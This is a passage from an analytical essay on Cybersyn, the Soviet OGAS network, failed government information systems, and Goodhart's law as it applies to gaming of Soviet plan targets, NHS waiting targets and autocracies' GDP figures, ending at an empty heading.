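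The critics had a stronger case about what such a system might become. Thomas's defence of Allende's government does not apply to the next government to inherit the machines. Beer himself worried that officials could use the tools to oppress people if they adopted them without the rest of his design. In 1973 the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited him to build similar systems, and he complained that this put him in a false position.

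### Did only the coup kill it?

Cuadernos de Beauchef's *Nostalgia del futuro* (2021), a University of Chile collection for the project's fiftieth anniversary, argues that the coup ended Cybersyn abruptly and that time has proved the project right. Some evidence supports the first claim. The number of participating firms was still growing, and after the October strike Corfo created a computing department to connect more of them and make more use of the data. The team had also prepared courses to teach workers how to use the new tools, but events interrupted these before they could show results. On 8 September 1973, three days before the coup, Allende asked for the operations room to be moved to the presidential palace, which suggests he had no plans to close the project.

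Beer blamed a lack of time. In *Designing Freedom*, the lectures he wrote in the months after the coup, he said that the team had done everything in two years and that "it was not fast enough", as Strix Research quotes him. If 30 firms had joined by August 1972, as planned, and 100 by May 1973, the team was adding about eight a month. At that rate, connecting the remaining 275 or so would have taken almost three more years, even if the government nationalised nothing else. In October 1972 Beer had hoped to transform all industrial management and bring Chilean industry to full capacity within one year.

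More time would not have solved every problem, though. Many managers seem to have had little interest in the system. Benadof described getting them to send their figures every day as a major frustration. Team members sometimes offered a free telex machine to win a manager's cooperation, and owners of private factories asked to join because they wanted one too. Tomás Kohn, the engineer who complained that he had not met one truly motivated manager, wrote that firms accepted his work only as a way to make traditional management more effective. He feared it might increase bureaucracy.

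Workers were even less involved in the system. The plans included simple operations rooms in the plants, with blackboards instead of screens, but most workers never learned that the system existed. The unfinished courses might have helped, but the coup was not the reason some engineers bypassed the workers despite explicit instructions to work with their committees.

The most telling case is Mademsa, an electrical goods manufacturer that stopped all work on Cybersyn while Allende was still president. Its state-appointed manager, Raimundo Beca, supported the project and remembered employees using the production figures to argue for bonuses and encourage collective effort. The work stopped when he left. Mademsa is only one factory, though, and is weak evidence of what happened at the other hundred.

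The economy was a bigger obstacle than any manager. Cybersyn measured production, but by 1973 Chile's worst problems were inflation, shortages, hoarding, strikes and political violence. The United States had cut aid and used its influence to block foreign credit, which also made imported equipment harder to afford. Flores, the project's founder, became a minister after the October strike and drew away from the project. According to Medina, he still thought it useful, but he came to believe that even a finished Cybersyn could not deal with runaway inflation, falling copper prices or the lack of credit. The magazine *Qué Pasa* had already raised a similar objection, asking sarcastically whether the computers had studied inflation and the queues.

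The economic record does not support the stronger claims for Cybersyn either. Chile's 7.7 per cent growth, sometimes credited to the project, came in Allende's first year in office, which ended on the day Beer arrived. Medina attributes the growth to higher employment and to wage increases that gave people more money to spend. The boom helped create the problem that Cybersyn was supposed to solve, because factories reached full capacity while demand kept rising.

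The coup is enough to explain why the project ended in September 1973. It doesn't explain why officials still relied mainly on the telex and a daily report after nearly two years, when the team had working prototypes of the software and the operations room. Jacobin's description of Cybersyn as a "masterful branding effort" goes too far, given what the network did in October 1972, though it fits the operations room much better.

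### When the government falls

After the coup, officers tried to understand the system and questioned members of its team, as well as computer experts who had never worked on it. One soldier stabbed the operations room's slides with a knife. The military soon lost interest. By 1975 it had adopted the programme of the "Chicago Boys", free-market economists who wanted to privatise most of the firms Allende had nationalised. Cybersyn was a tool for managing those firms from Santiago, so the new government had no use for it.

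A peaceful change of government might also have ended Cybersyn. The opposition Christian Democrats had tried in 1971 to require a new law for every expropriation. If they or the right had won the presidential election due in 1976, they would probably have sold many of the factories and let the project lapse. A tax office usually survives a change of government because every government needs revenue, but Cybersyn depended on a large nationalised sector, which Chile's parties were fighting over.

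Some of Cybersyn's components could have been useful to other governments. According to Beer, members of the opposition wrote to congratulate him on the design, apart from its emphasis on worker participation. A more neutral project, such as a faster statistical service for any government, might have had a better chance of surviving. But Flores had invited Beer to help run the nationalised firms, and Allende wanted a system that would give power to workers. A neutral project would have done much less for either aim.

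## Why do government agencies resist shared information systems?

Soviet scientists tried for three decades to build a shared information network, but failed. The same party held power throughout, without a coup, and its leaders repeatedly endorsed the idea in public. The usual explanation, that Soviet agencies would not share their information, is largely true, but the agencies had understandable reasons for refusing, and there were other obstacles.

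### What an agency loses by sharing

Agencies can lose funding or become redundant when others have access to the same information. Suppose a ministry needs 95 million roubles to meet its plan and asks for 100 million. If only the ministry knows its real costs, the finance ministry may suspect padding but cannot prove it. If both can see the same ledger, the finance ministry can cut the extra 5 million, leaving the ministry without a cushion against a late delivery. Similarly, if the planning agency can look up every factory's output, people may ask why the country needs a separate statistical office.

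The savings from a shared information system go to the state as a whole, while each agency bears the cost of connecting and the risk of exposure. Officials can therefore refuse to share without being corrupt or stupid. In the mid-1960s, Soviet economists asked the Ministry of Defence to open the network it was building to civilian use. The ministry's leaders replied that they got all the money they asked for while the economists got nothing, and that "if we cooperate, neither of us will get any money". Gerovitch recounts this exchange in *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009).

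### Ten agencies, ten vetoes

A plan can fail even when every agency is fairly well disposed towards it. If ten agencies must all agree, and each does so with probability 0.9 independently of the others, the chance that all ten agree is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

If ten agencies must all approve a shared information system, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, the plan has about a 35 per cent chance of passing. With twenty agencies, that chance falls to about 12 per cent. To give the plan an even chance with ten agencies, each would have to be about 93 per cent likely to agree. If every refusal sends the plan back for two years of redrafting, and each new draft has the same 35 per cent chance, the plan meets nearly two refusals on average before it passes, adding almost four years.

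Agencies probably do not decide independently. If all ten follow the same signal from above, the chance that they all agree is 90 per cent, which is why reformers look for a powerful patron. Agencies can also agree to a plan after removing the parts they dislike, so the calculation understates the damage they can do without voting no.

A designer can avoid much of this problem by building a system that works with whichever agencies join. With the same ten agencies, it would have nine members on average. Estonia came close to this by linking databases without merging them. This approach was much harder for Glushkov, because a computer can't work out the best plan for a whole economy if its data leave out large parts of it.

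### How OGAS shrank

Colonel Kitov made the first attempt in 1959, when he wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposing to use computers in running the economy. Khrushchev never saw the letter, although it reached Leonid Brezhnev, his eventual successor. A second letter reached no leader. Kitov then faced a show trial and lost his party membership and his military post, according to *Benjamin Peters, How Not to Network a Nation* (Mamali, 2017).

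Glushkov had better connections. In November 1962 Alexei Kosygin, then first deputy prime minister, told him to start work on a computerised system for managing the economy. Glushkov visited about a hundred factories, mines and farms in 1963 and spent a week studying the Central Statistical Administration. The resulting design had three levels. Bodrova and Kalinov's *On the Fate of Computing Equipment Production and Automated Control Systems Creation* lists them as one computer centre in Moscow, 200 in other large cities and about 20,000 terminals at economically important sites. The design let authorised users anywhere query data held elsewhere. Glushkov put the cost at 20 billion roubles over fifteen years and promised a return of at least 100 billion. He also told Kosygin that the job would be harder than the space and nuclear programmes combined.

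The account of what happened next comes mainly from Glushkov, who dictated his memories in hospital in January 1982, less than three weeks before he died. Malinovsky's *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* prints them at length. The first commission to review the plan removed its entire economic part and left only the network. Vadim Starovsky, the head of the Central Statistical Administration, argued that his agency owed its existence to Lenin, did its job well and already gave the state all the information it needed. In November 1964 the government handed the plan to Starovsky's agency to rework.

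The statisticians spent two years designing a way to process their existing paperwork, rather than what Glushkov had proposed. They counted the documents passing through their offices in two remote places, Arkhangelsk and Nukus, and concluded that computers there would have to perform 2,000 operations a second. A leading Soviet machine of the mid-1950s could already perform 8,000.

A new commission rejected their version, and the government gave the project to Gosplan, the state planning committee. By 1968, Glushkov says, Gosplan had produced no design, only a decree that every ministry would build its own system and that these would somehow be merged later. "Everyone breathed a sigh of relief," he recalled. His dates may be wrong, since Bodrova and Kalinov cite a March 1966 decree that made ministries responsible for their own systems.

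Economists also opposed OGAS. They persuaded Kosygin, by then prime minister, that a reform of economic incentives would cost only the paper for the decree, and he tried it in 1965. The reform disappointed, and *Technology and Decision Making* (1980) suggests that OGAS then became attractive again as a technical substitute. News of ARPANET also helped revive interest. In April 1969 the party leadership ordered new proposals and set up a commission under Vladimir Kirillin, the head of the State Committee on Science and Technology, with Glushkov as his deputy.

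This time Glushkov wanted a new state committee, with its own research institutes, to modernise the whole of government administration. He won over every member of the commission except the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov. The Politburo then met without its two most important members. Brezhnev was in Baku, and Kosygin was at the funeral of the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. Garbuzov told the meeting that a poultry farm near Minsk had raised egg production by using a computer to play music when a hen laid an egg and to switch the lights on and off. He said the country should automate its poultry farms before attempting anything more ambitious.

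As a compromise, the Politburo created a department inside Kirillin's existing committee and approved a network of computer centres, but dropped the economic models. Peters dates the meeting to 1 October 1970 in an excerpt reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Soviet internet* (2016). Bodrova and Kalinov, working from party archives, date the decision to 30 September and the decree that followed to 8 October. The name OGAS stayed in party documents for another decade, so someone reading the official plans might have thought the project was going well.

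Two years later Glushkov heard what he believed had really happened. Garbuzov, he was told, had warned Kosygin that the party's Central Committee would use the new state committee to check up on Kosygin's own economic decisions. If the story is true, it is the clearest example of turf conflict in the affair, because the information at stake concerned the prime minister himself. But Glushkov heard it second-hand, and he was not a neutral witness. He also suspected that a CIA disinformation campaign had influenced the Central Committee, but offered little evidence beyond some hostile newspaper articles.

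### What the historians make of it

Gerovitch's article "InterNyet" and Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation* are the standard accounts in English of why the Soviet Union never built a national computer network, and they agree that institutions mattered more than technology. Gerovitch describes how officials used endless reviews and reorganisations to stall the economic reform that the network was meant to serve, which left the network without a purpose. Peters adds that the Soviet economy was formally a hierarchy but worked as what he calls a heterarchy, in which officials answered to several competing authorities and got things done by trading favours. A transparent network threatened this trade in favours, and therefore the personal power of nearly everyone it would have connected.

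The agreement between Peters and Gerovitch is weaker evidence because they did not reach it independently. Peters says in his prologue, which Obsolete Capitalism (2016) reprints, that a draft of Gerovitch's article became the basis for his book.

Peters summarises his argument by saying that American capitalists behaved like socialists while Soviet socialists behaved like capitalists. Gottlieb (2016) calls this thesis specious in *Soviet or Internet*. He argues that the Soviet Union could not have produced a civilian internet because it had no civilian sphere independent of the state, and he complains that Peters explains too little of how the proposed systems would have worked. John Gilbey, a computer scientist who also reviewed Peters, wanted more technical detail too. He points out that the planned network was complex and rigidly directed, almost the opposite of the flexible networks the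 West was then developing.

The historian Loren Graham objects in his review of Peters that rivalry between institutions was inherent in the Soviet system, because people who could not compete for money competed for prestige and influence. If so, OGAS was never a realistic option. Peters, however, told Hutchings in *An Interview with Benjamin Peters* that the same institutional unrest that stopped the networks could also have allowed them.

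Graham is probably right about OGAS, but Soviet institutions did not block every network. A single command and plenty of money allowed the armed forces to build their own in the 1960s. The networks that failed were between ministries, which is roughly what one would expect from the veto arithmetic.

### Inside the factories

Ministries did install computers once they could keep control of them. The government allotted 21 to 23 billion roubles to automated management systems from 1966 to 1985, including the amount projected for the last five years. This was slightly more than Glushkov had asked for, but most of it went into separate systems that could not exchange data. Gerovitch reports in *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Nautilus, 2015) that the number of documents circulating in the economy rose from about 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to 800 billion by the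 mid-1980s, and that a factory manager needed more than 60 signatures to produce an ordinary flat iron.

The CIA's *Enterprise-Level Computing in the Soviet Economy* (1987), which an outside contractor wrote largely from Soviet publications, gives the best picture of the factories. After two decades, fewer than 10 per cent of enterprises had a computerised management system. In industry the share was 8.4 per cent, or 3,672 systems among some 44,000 enterprises. These percentages slightly exaggerate the failure, because about a third of enterprises with more than 500 employees had a system, and those enterprises made a disproportionate share of the country's goods. But most of the systems did little more than bookkeeping.

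The study argues that managers feared losing their ability to control and manipulate information. They requested more materials than they needed, concealed spare capacity and paid workers who were idle because supplies had not arrived. With separate paper files, a discrepancy might never be noticed, and a manager who was caught could blame a calculating error. A fully integrated system would leave a director "naked before his critics". The study infers this fear from the managers' incentives and from the dull reports they chose to generate. It did not survey the managers, few of whom would have admitted to the fear.

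Honest managers had little reason to want the systems either. The Barnaul Radio Factory, which had one of the best-known installations in the country, sent its ministry accurate computer calculations of the materials it needed, but the ministry kept cutting its requests. A television plant in Lviv could monitor production to the minute but planned its supplies only to within three to four months, so it lost almost as much working time as before. In the construction industry, specialists created 22 planning models, but only two were in use a decade later.

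### Bad machines and bad telephone lines

Soviet computer hardware was poor enough to raise doubts about whether bureaucratic resistance explains the failure of shared information systems there. In 1967 the Soviet Union had 1,470 working computers and the United States more than 40,000, according to Bodrova and Kalinov. The Central Economic Mathematical Institute, which was supposed to develop the theory of a computerised economy, received its first computer that year and had to install it in a local high school. In the mid-1980s the most common mainframes still broke down about once a week. Networks relied mainly on ordinary telephone and telegraph lines, and dedicated lines were expensive and only somewhat better.

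The CIA study nevertheless judged the economic and social setting "more decisive" than the equipment. Its best evidence is that by the mid-1980s users no longer named hardware and software as their main concerns, while managers remained reluctant. Soviet organisations also used their scarce computers at less than half of capacity, which suggests that a shortage of machines was not the only problem.

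That argument works better for the 1980s than for the 1960s. According to the same study, the necessary hardware was not available when planners first analysed the national network between 1964 and 1966. Even if Starovsky and Garbuzov had both supported Glushkov, he would still have been trying to connect thousands of sites with machines that the country did not have. Inadequate equipment could therefore have stopped OGAS in its first decade, although bad incentives could have stopped it later. The shortages were not entirely separate from politics, however. By September 1969, Gosplan had released only 12 million of the 68 million roubles in extra construction money promised to the ministry for instrument building for 1969 and 1970.

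### Two failures in democracies

The National Programme for IT in the NHS, England's public health service, began in 2002 and was meant to give patients electronic records that different parts of the service could share. Its expected cost eventually reached £11.4 billion. The Department of Health tried to avoid the problem of many vetoes by buying centrally. It divided England into five regions and signed long contracts with four suppliers, leaving individual hospitals with little say.

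Two of the four suppliers had gone by 2008. In May 2011 the National Audit Office, which checks public spending for Parliament, reported that the programme would not achieve its original vision and that the £2.7 billion spent so far on detailed care records had not been value for money. The government announced in September that it would dismantle the programme. Some parts had worked, including a broadband network and digital storage for X-rays, which hospitals could use without reorganising the rest of their work.

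Protecting their own authority was only a small part of why hospitals resisted. They worked in different ways and already had different computers, and suppliers underestimated how much they would have to adapt a standard product. Central contracts removed the hospitals' power to reject a system at the start, when acting on their objections would have cost little, but did not give the department a system that hospitals could use.

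The FBI's Virtual Case File is a better test of whether such projects fail without rivalry between agencies, because the FBI wanted the system for its own agents. It was supposed to replace an outdated system for managing investigations, but the FBI abandoned it in 2005 after spending about $170 million. The Justice Department's inspector general, who audited the project that year, blamed poorly defined and changing requirements, unrealistic schedules and weak management. After the attacks of September 2001, the FBI had switched from improving access to its old systems to building a new one. The contract lacked firm milestones and penalties, so the FBI had few ways to stop the work when things went wrong. A successor, Sentinel, came into use across the bureau in 2012.

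A large information system can therefore fail with hardly any conflict between agencies. The requirements for OGAS also kept changing, because each commission rewrote the plan, and OGAS was far larger than either of these projects. Unanimous support in the Politburo would have removed one obstacle, but Glushkov would still have faced most of the problems that later caused the FBI's project to fail.

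Agencies have continued to face these problems even after agreeing to share systems. In 2013, the US Department of Veterans Affairs and the Department of Defense abandoned a plan for a joint health record system. Veterans Affairs later bought the same commercial product that Defense had chosen, but halted most new installations in April 2023 to fix problems at the first hospitals. In March 2025, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported that Veterans Affairs still needed an updated cost estimate and schedule.

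### When refusal is reasonable

Glushkov's plan deserved scrutiny, even though his story and the poultry speech make his opponents look foolish. A finance minister ought to question a plan that costs 20 billion roubles, depends on machines nobody can supply and has a projected fivefold return. Mamali notes that Glushkov also proposed a state dossier on every worker. In a country with a powerful secret police, some of the barriers between databases were the only protection some people had.

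Local managers sometimes knew that a central plan was bad. Specialists once designed a plan to reduce the metal in pipes, but it worsened the factories' results, Gosplan did not accept it, and customers did not want the resulting mix of pipes. According to a Soviet account quoted in the CIA study, only the institute that had proposed the method gained from it. Even padding had a legitimate use, because a factory with no spare steel had to stop when a delivery was late. An agency's objection deserves more weight if the agency can name work that a shared system would damage than if it can name only the risk that somebody will see its figures.

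The Soviet fishing ministry used computers to calculate the best plan for each trawler's voyage, but let captains choose a different one. The captains' plans were 3 to 4 per cent better than those made by traditional methods, and the computer's best plans would have added another 7 to 8 per cent. This compromise gave up about two-thirds of the possible gain but produced a system that captains were willing to use.

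## What happens when people are judged by numbers they report?

Soviet managers disliked computers partly because their careers depended on figures they supplied themselves. English hospital managers were in a similar position after 2000. In both cases some people falsified the figures, and others reported honestly but neglected whatever the figures left out.

The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. A statistical regularity tends to break down once it is used for control. Goodhart was writing about monetary policy. The money supply and inflation had moved together, so governments set targets for the money supply to try to control inflation, and the relationship weakened. Bevan and Hood explain that people change their behaviour when they know somebody will use their data to control them.

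They apply the law to Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who killed at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistical method devised after his arrest would have flagged him in 1988 based on the number of deaths at his practice. But Shipman seems to have stopped killing whenever he thought he was under suspicion. If he had known about the method and its threshold, he would probably have stayed below it. The old records gave a reliable signal only because he didn't know anyone would use them that way.

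### How Soviet managers handled the plan

Bevan and Hood describe three kinds of gaming that lasted throughout the 60-year history of Soviet targets.

The ratchet effect arises when planners base next year's target on this year's output. Suppose a factory has a target of 100 tonnes, could make 125, and earns a bonus whenever it beats its target. If the director makes 125 tonnes at once, the factory earns only one bonus, because next year's target is 125. If the director raises output by 5 tonnes a year, the factory earns a bonus five years running. The economist Alec Nove wrote in 1958 that a wise director fulfils the plan by 105 per cent but never by 125.

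Planners could avoid this by giving every factory the same target, but that produces a threshold effect. Weak factories have to improve, while strong ones can let their performance slip to the required level. Bevan and Hood point out that fixing either effect tends to make the other worse.

Output distortion means meeting the target at the expense of things nobody measures. Soviet factories mainly sacrificed quality, which remained a problem from Stalin to Gorbachev. The officials who supervised the factories often tolerated gaming and sometimes encouraged it, because their own superiors judged them by the same indicators.

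### Rewarding one job and not another

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of workers who have several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. A much simpler example shows how it works. An eye clinic has 10 hours of staff time a day to divide between new patients and follow-up appointments. Each extra hour does some good, but less than the hour before. If the clinic spends *h* hours on either group, that group's benefit is

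benefit = 20*h* − *h*²

A manager who cares only about patients gives each group 5 hours, for a total benefit of 150. Now suppose the ministry rewards the clinic for time spent on new patients. The manager still cares about both groups but also wants the reward, which we can measure in the same units as patients' benefit.

| Reward per hour on new patients | Hours on new patients | Hours on follow-ups | Benefit to new patients | Benefit to follow-up patients | Total benefit |
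|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| 8 | 7 | 3 | 91 | 51 | 142 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

With a reward of 8, the manager moves time to new patients until a little more time is worth the same to the manager with either group. This happens at 7 hours for new patients and 3 for follow-ups, where extra time brings 6 units of benefit an hour for new patients and 14 for follow-ups, and the reward of 8 makes up the difference. The ministry looks only at new patients, so it sees a 21 per cent improvement, although patients as a whole are worse off.

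The result changes if the reward also makes people work harder. If staff put in an eleventh hour, the manager would spend 7.5 hours on new patients and 3.5 on follow-ups, and the total benefit would be 151.5, slightly more than before. So whether a target does good depends on how much new effort it produces and how much existing effort it shifts from other work. Holmström and Milgrom showed that when important work is hard to measure, the best contract can be a fixed salary with no bonus. Adding measures doesn't necessarily help, because poor ones cause distortions of their own.

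A large English hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-ups, which had no target, according to a 2003 parliamentary committee report that Bevan and Hood cite. Staff incident forms showed that 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result, and the true number is probably higher.

### Economic growth, seen from space

Governments also report figures about themselves, and an autocratic government can punish people who produce unwelcome ones. Stalin's government executed the officials in charge of the 1937 census because it disliked their results.

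Economists can't audit a dictatorship's accounts, but satellites can measure how much light a country gives off at night. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) compared this light with reported growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. The data cover 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. Martinez used a Freedom House index to measure how democratic each country was.

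Martinez tests whether the same increase in light goes with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies, which doesn't require light to measure output exactly. If 10 per cent more light goes with 3 per cent more reported GDP in democracies but about 4 per cent more in autocracies, then either autocracies really produce more for the same increase in light or they exaggerate. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so a true rate of 2 per cent becomes a reported 2.7 per cent. Over 21 years, that would make an economy look about 15 per cent larger than it was.

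The gap remains after Martinez allows for many ways in which autocracies' economies may differ, including their level of development. It is also larger where a government has more reason to exaggerate or faces fewer constraints. The most persuasive evidence is a pattern across the components of GDP that a difference in street lighting would not explain. Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy that autocracies don't seem to inflate their figures for international trade, which outsiders can check. The exaggeration is concentrated in public investment and government consumption, which outsiders can't easily verify.

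The 35 per cent figure is less certain than the finding that autocracies exaggerate. The relationship between light and output varies widely between countries, and economists who allow for this get markedly smaller estimates of exaggeration. The figure is also an average, so it can't show whether a particular government lied in a particular year.

### "Targets and terror" in English hospitals

The NHS in England provides better evidence about targets, because it can be compared with its neighbours. From 2001 the Department of Health published annual star ratings, which combined about 50 kinds of target into a single score from zero to three stars. A few key targets, mainly about waiting, mattered most. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) recounts that the health secretary called the first 12 hospitals with no stars the "dirty dozen",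 and that six of their chief executives lost their jobs. Nurses at one hospital with no stars asked for changing rooms because strangers were accosting them in the street when they wore their uniforms.

The official figures improved very quickly. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency (A&E) departments. Between April and June 2004, only 5.3 per cent did, although more people were using the service. Long waits for planned hospital admission almost disappeared too. According to the official figures, practically no patient in England had been waiting more than 12 months at the end of March 2003, compared with 10 per cent of those on the list in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland.

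Some of the reported improvement was false. Ambulances had to reach 75 per cent of category A calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts (the organisations that run the service) had "corrected" some response times to less than eight minutes. The number of responses normally declines gradually from one minute to the next, but in these trusts a graph of response times could show a spike at eight minutes and a shortage just above it. Trusts also had a lot of freedom in deciding which calls counted as category A, and the share they put in it ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent.

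Hospitals also had other ways to improve their numbers, many of which didn't require false entries. Doctors told the British Medical Association in surveys that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring A&E waits. Some hospitals made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which left fewer ambulances for other emergencies. Hospitals also had to give patients a bed within 12 hours of deciding to admit them, and some met this rule by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

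Nobody checked systematically how common any of this was. In 2002 the Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, made spot checks at 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three. The studies that Bevan and Hood cite suggest that between 7 and 33 per cent of organisations gamed their targets, depending on the target and the kind of gaming. Bevan and Hood conclude that the reported improvements were dramatic but that nobody knows how much of the improvement was real.

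Patient surveys offer a rough check on the hospitals' figures. In 2004/05 hospitals officially dealt with 96 per cent of A&E patients within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients in a national survey said they had been dealt with in that time. Some of the 19-point gap may come from imperfect memories or disagreement about when a visit began, but it is too large to ignore. The survey figure had still risen from 69 per cent two years earlier, so patients, who had no reason to overstate the hospitals' performance, also reported that waits were getting shorter.

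### Four things a good figure can mean

Suppose a hospital reports that it dealt with 98 per cent of A&E patients within four hours. Bevan and Hood argue that a ministry can't tell from this figure alone which of four things has happened.

| What happened | How it might look in this hospital | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| All is well | Patients move through quickly and get good care everywhere | The checks below find nothing |
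| Unmeasured work suffered | A&E is fast because managers took nurses from other wards | A visit to the other wards |
| The hospital hit the target and missed the point | Patients wait in ambulances outside before the clock starts | Ambulance records, or asking patients |
| The hospital missed the target and hid it | Staff enter a five-hour wait as just under four | An audit of individual records |

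How likely each is depends on what sort of people run hospitals. Bevan and Hood sort them into four types. "Saints" report their own failures unprompted. "Honest triers" don't volunteer bad news but don't hide it. "Reactive gamers" share the ministry's goals but will cheat if they have a reason and an opportunity. The fourth type is "rational maniacs" such as Shipman. A London hospital behaved like a saint in 2000, when it suspended its own heart and lung transplants after a run of bad results.

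Setting targets can change how many managers report honestly. A manager who truthfully reports 90 per cent and loses a star, while a neighbour falsely reports 98 per cent and keeps one, learns that honesty is penalised. It is therefore unsafe to judge a planned target by how truthfully people report before anything depends on the figures.

The ratings could also miss poor care. One study found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult critical care. In the 1990s a children's heart surgery unit in Bristol had very high death rates and didn't conceal them, but those deaths would not have lowered the hospital's star rating.

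### The case for targets

Gwyn Bevan, who documented much of this gaming, is also one of the strongest defenders of targets. He helped develop the star ratings while working at the health inspectorate, so he was not a neutral observer, but he and Hamblin rely on a good comparison. All four parts of the United Kingdom eventually adopted the same ambulance target of 75 per cent within eight minutes, but only England publicly ranked its ambulance services and punished those that failed.

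In England, 3 of 32 services met the target in 2000–01, before star ratings applied to them. Four years later, 26 of 31 did. Wales was supposed to reach 75 per cent by the end of 2001. It didn't, and its government lowered the requirement to 65 per cent in 2004 and 60 per cent in 2005. English services that reached less than 65 per cent risked a zero rating.

English services had no eight-minute target for less urgent calls in the star ratings. Only one service reached 75 per cent of them within eight minutes in any of the five years, and the worst performance fell from 35 per cent to 27 per cent. The target, not a general improvement in ambulances, seems to have produced the gain for urgent calls. The Holmström–Milgrom model predicts this pattern, but it isn't necessarily a distortion, since most people would want an ambulance service to put heart attacks first.

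Bevan and Hamblin describe an experiment with 24 Wisconsin hospitals that suggests why publicity worked. Researchers published a report on the quality of some hospitals, sent private reports to the managers of others, and gave a third group no report. Hospitals in the public group made significantly greater efforts to improve. They didn't gain or lose patients as a result of the report, so managers seem to have acted to protect their reputations rather than their market share. Bevan and Hamblin infer that a system must be able to embarrass people to have much effect, and that any such system will also tempt people to cheat.

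The comparison still relies on official figures, which English services had more reason to falsify. But Scotland left many waiting patients out of its published statistics, which would have made England's advantage in hospital waits look smaller than it was. LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure* reports that Scotland later caught up, after it strengthened accountability for its own targets. That makes it harder to attribute the difference to something unique to England. The LSE summary also acknowledges that targets with sanctions can worsen performance where the available measures are only proxies, as in policing.

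None of this shows that faster treatment made anyone healthier. The best evidence on whether it did comes from Gruber, Hoe and Stoye's *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2023). The four-hour target applied throughout England, so they had no control group, and they had no systematic data on waits from before it came into force. They therefore looked at what happened around the four-hour mark.

Their method is called bunching. Without a target, the number of patients leaving A&E should change smoothly from one ten-minute interval to the next. Suppose a smooth curve predicts that 1,000 patients will leave in the last ten minutes before four hours and 900 in the ten minutes after. If the records show 1,700 and 200, the target has probably moved about 700 patients from after the four-hour mark to before it. Researchers can then compare what happened to patients around the mark with what the smooth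 curve predicts.

Gruber and colleagues estimate that the target shortened waits by 21 minutes, or 8 per cent, for the patients it affected. Those who left within four hours only because of the target left an average of 59 minutes sooner. Deaths within 30 days fell by 14 per cent among affected patients. After a year, the reduction was only 3 per cent, because the absolute reduction had shrunk slightly while many more patients had died of all causes.

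Doctors did distort their decisions to meet the target, ordering more tests and admitting more people to wards. They often apparently admitted patients just to end the recorded wait, since the extra patients received little further treatment. Government payments to hospitals for inpatients rose by about 5 per cent. But the extra admissions probably don't explain the lives saved. Sicker patients had bigger reductions in both waiting and deaths, though their chance of admission changed no more than other patients'. When wards were crowded, the target had a different effect on admissions but much the same effect on deaths.

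The study's main weakness is its assumption that doctors didn't choose which patients to hurry based on their chances of survival. If they hurried those who looked most likely to survive, the death rate among patients whose waits ended just before four hours would fall even if speed did no good. Gruber and colleagues compared patients' recorded characteristics and found little meaningful difference, but doctors can see things that the records don't include. The study also estimates only the target's short-term effect with hospitals' existing technology, and it doesn't cover patients elsewhere in the hospital who may have waited longer for a nurse or a bed.

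Even so, the mortality estimate changes how we should read the spike at four hours. Bevan and Hood list a similar spike as evidence of gaming, and some of it may have been. But falsifying records doesn't prevent deaths, so if the estimate is even roughly right, many of those patients were treated sooner, and the target saved lives but also encouraged some pointless admissions. This result is more favourable than that of the review cited earlier, which found no consistent improvement in clinical outcomes.

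### Four remedies

Independent audit is the natural remedy for false reporting. Bevan and Hood complain that English health care had plenty of inspectors and auditors but almost nobody whose job was to check the performance data. They suspect ministers preferred not to check because the reported improvements made them look good too. An auditor outside the ministry would have less reason to ignore false figures. The night-light study supports this, since autocracies appear to exaggerate least where other people hold a copy of the figures. AI could make it cheaper to check large numbers of records. But an audit might not have helped the patients who lost their sight, because the hospital's figures for new appointments may have been accurate.

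Unpredictable measurement reduces some of the gaming that auditors miss. If a ministry measures A&E waits in one known week each quarter, a hospital can hire extra staff for that week. If the week is secret, the hospital has to hire them for all 13 weeks or risk being measured without them. Unpredictability also helps with neglected tasks. In the eye clinic, the ministry could toss a coin at the end of each month to decide whether to reward new appointments or follow-ups at 8 units an hour. The manager would then expect 4 units for an hour on either and have no reason to favour one, so the clinic would go back to 5 hours each.

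Bevan and Hood recommend publishing the rules in advance and the results afterwards, while keeping the exact measurements secret in between. They compare this to speed cameras, where drivers may know the location but not whether the camera is on. However, a manager could lose a job because of one unlucky month. Choosing measurements at random also still leaves out anything that nobody knows how to measure.

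Patient surveys collect information from people whose careers don't depend on the answers. They revealed the gap between 96 and 77 per cent, and they could also reveal that a hospital keeps people in ambulances. But patients can judge a wait better than they can judge a diagnosis, and a survey with few replies from each hospital can't rank hospitals precisely.

Inspection can find problems that nobody thought to measure. In American and Australian nursing homes, inspectors rarely complete a visit without a useful tip-off from staff. Bevan and Hood suggest that a visit to Bristol might have exposed the problems in the heart unit, where staff were distressed by what was happening. But visits are expensive and infrequent, and inspectors' impressions are harder to compare than numbers. In the mid-2000s the English system was moving away from inspection, towards self-assessment and data already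 on file.

A sensible ministry would probably use all four, with audits to catch false figures and random visits to catch neglected work. Bevan and Hood expect such measures to reduce gaming but not eliminate it. The arguments for them are mostly theoretical, and a trial that tested different remedies in different hospitals would be more informative.

### League tables return

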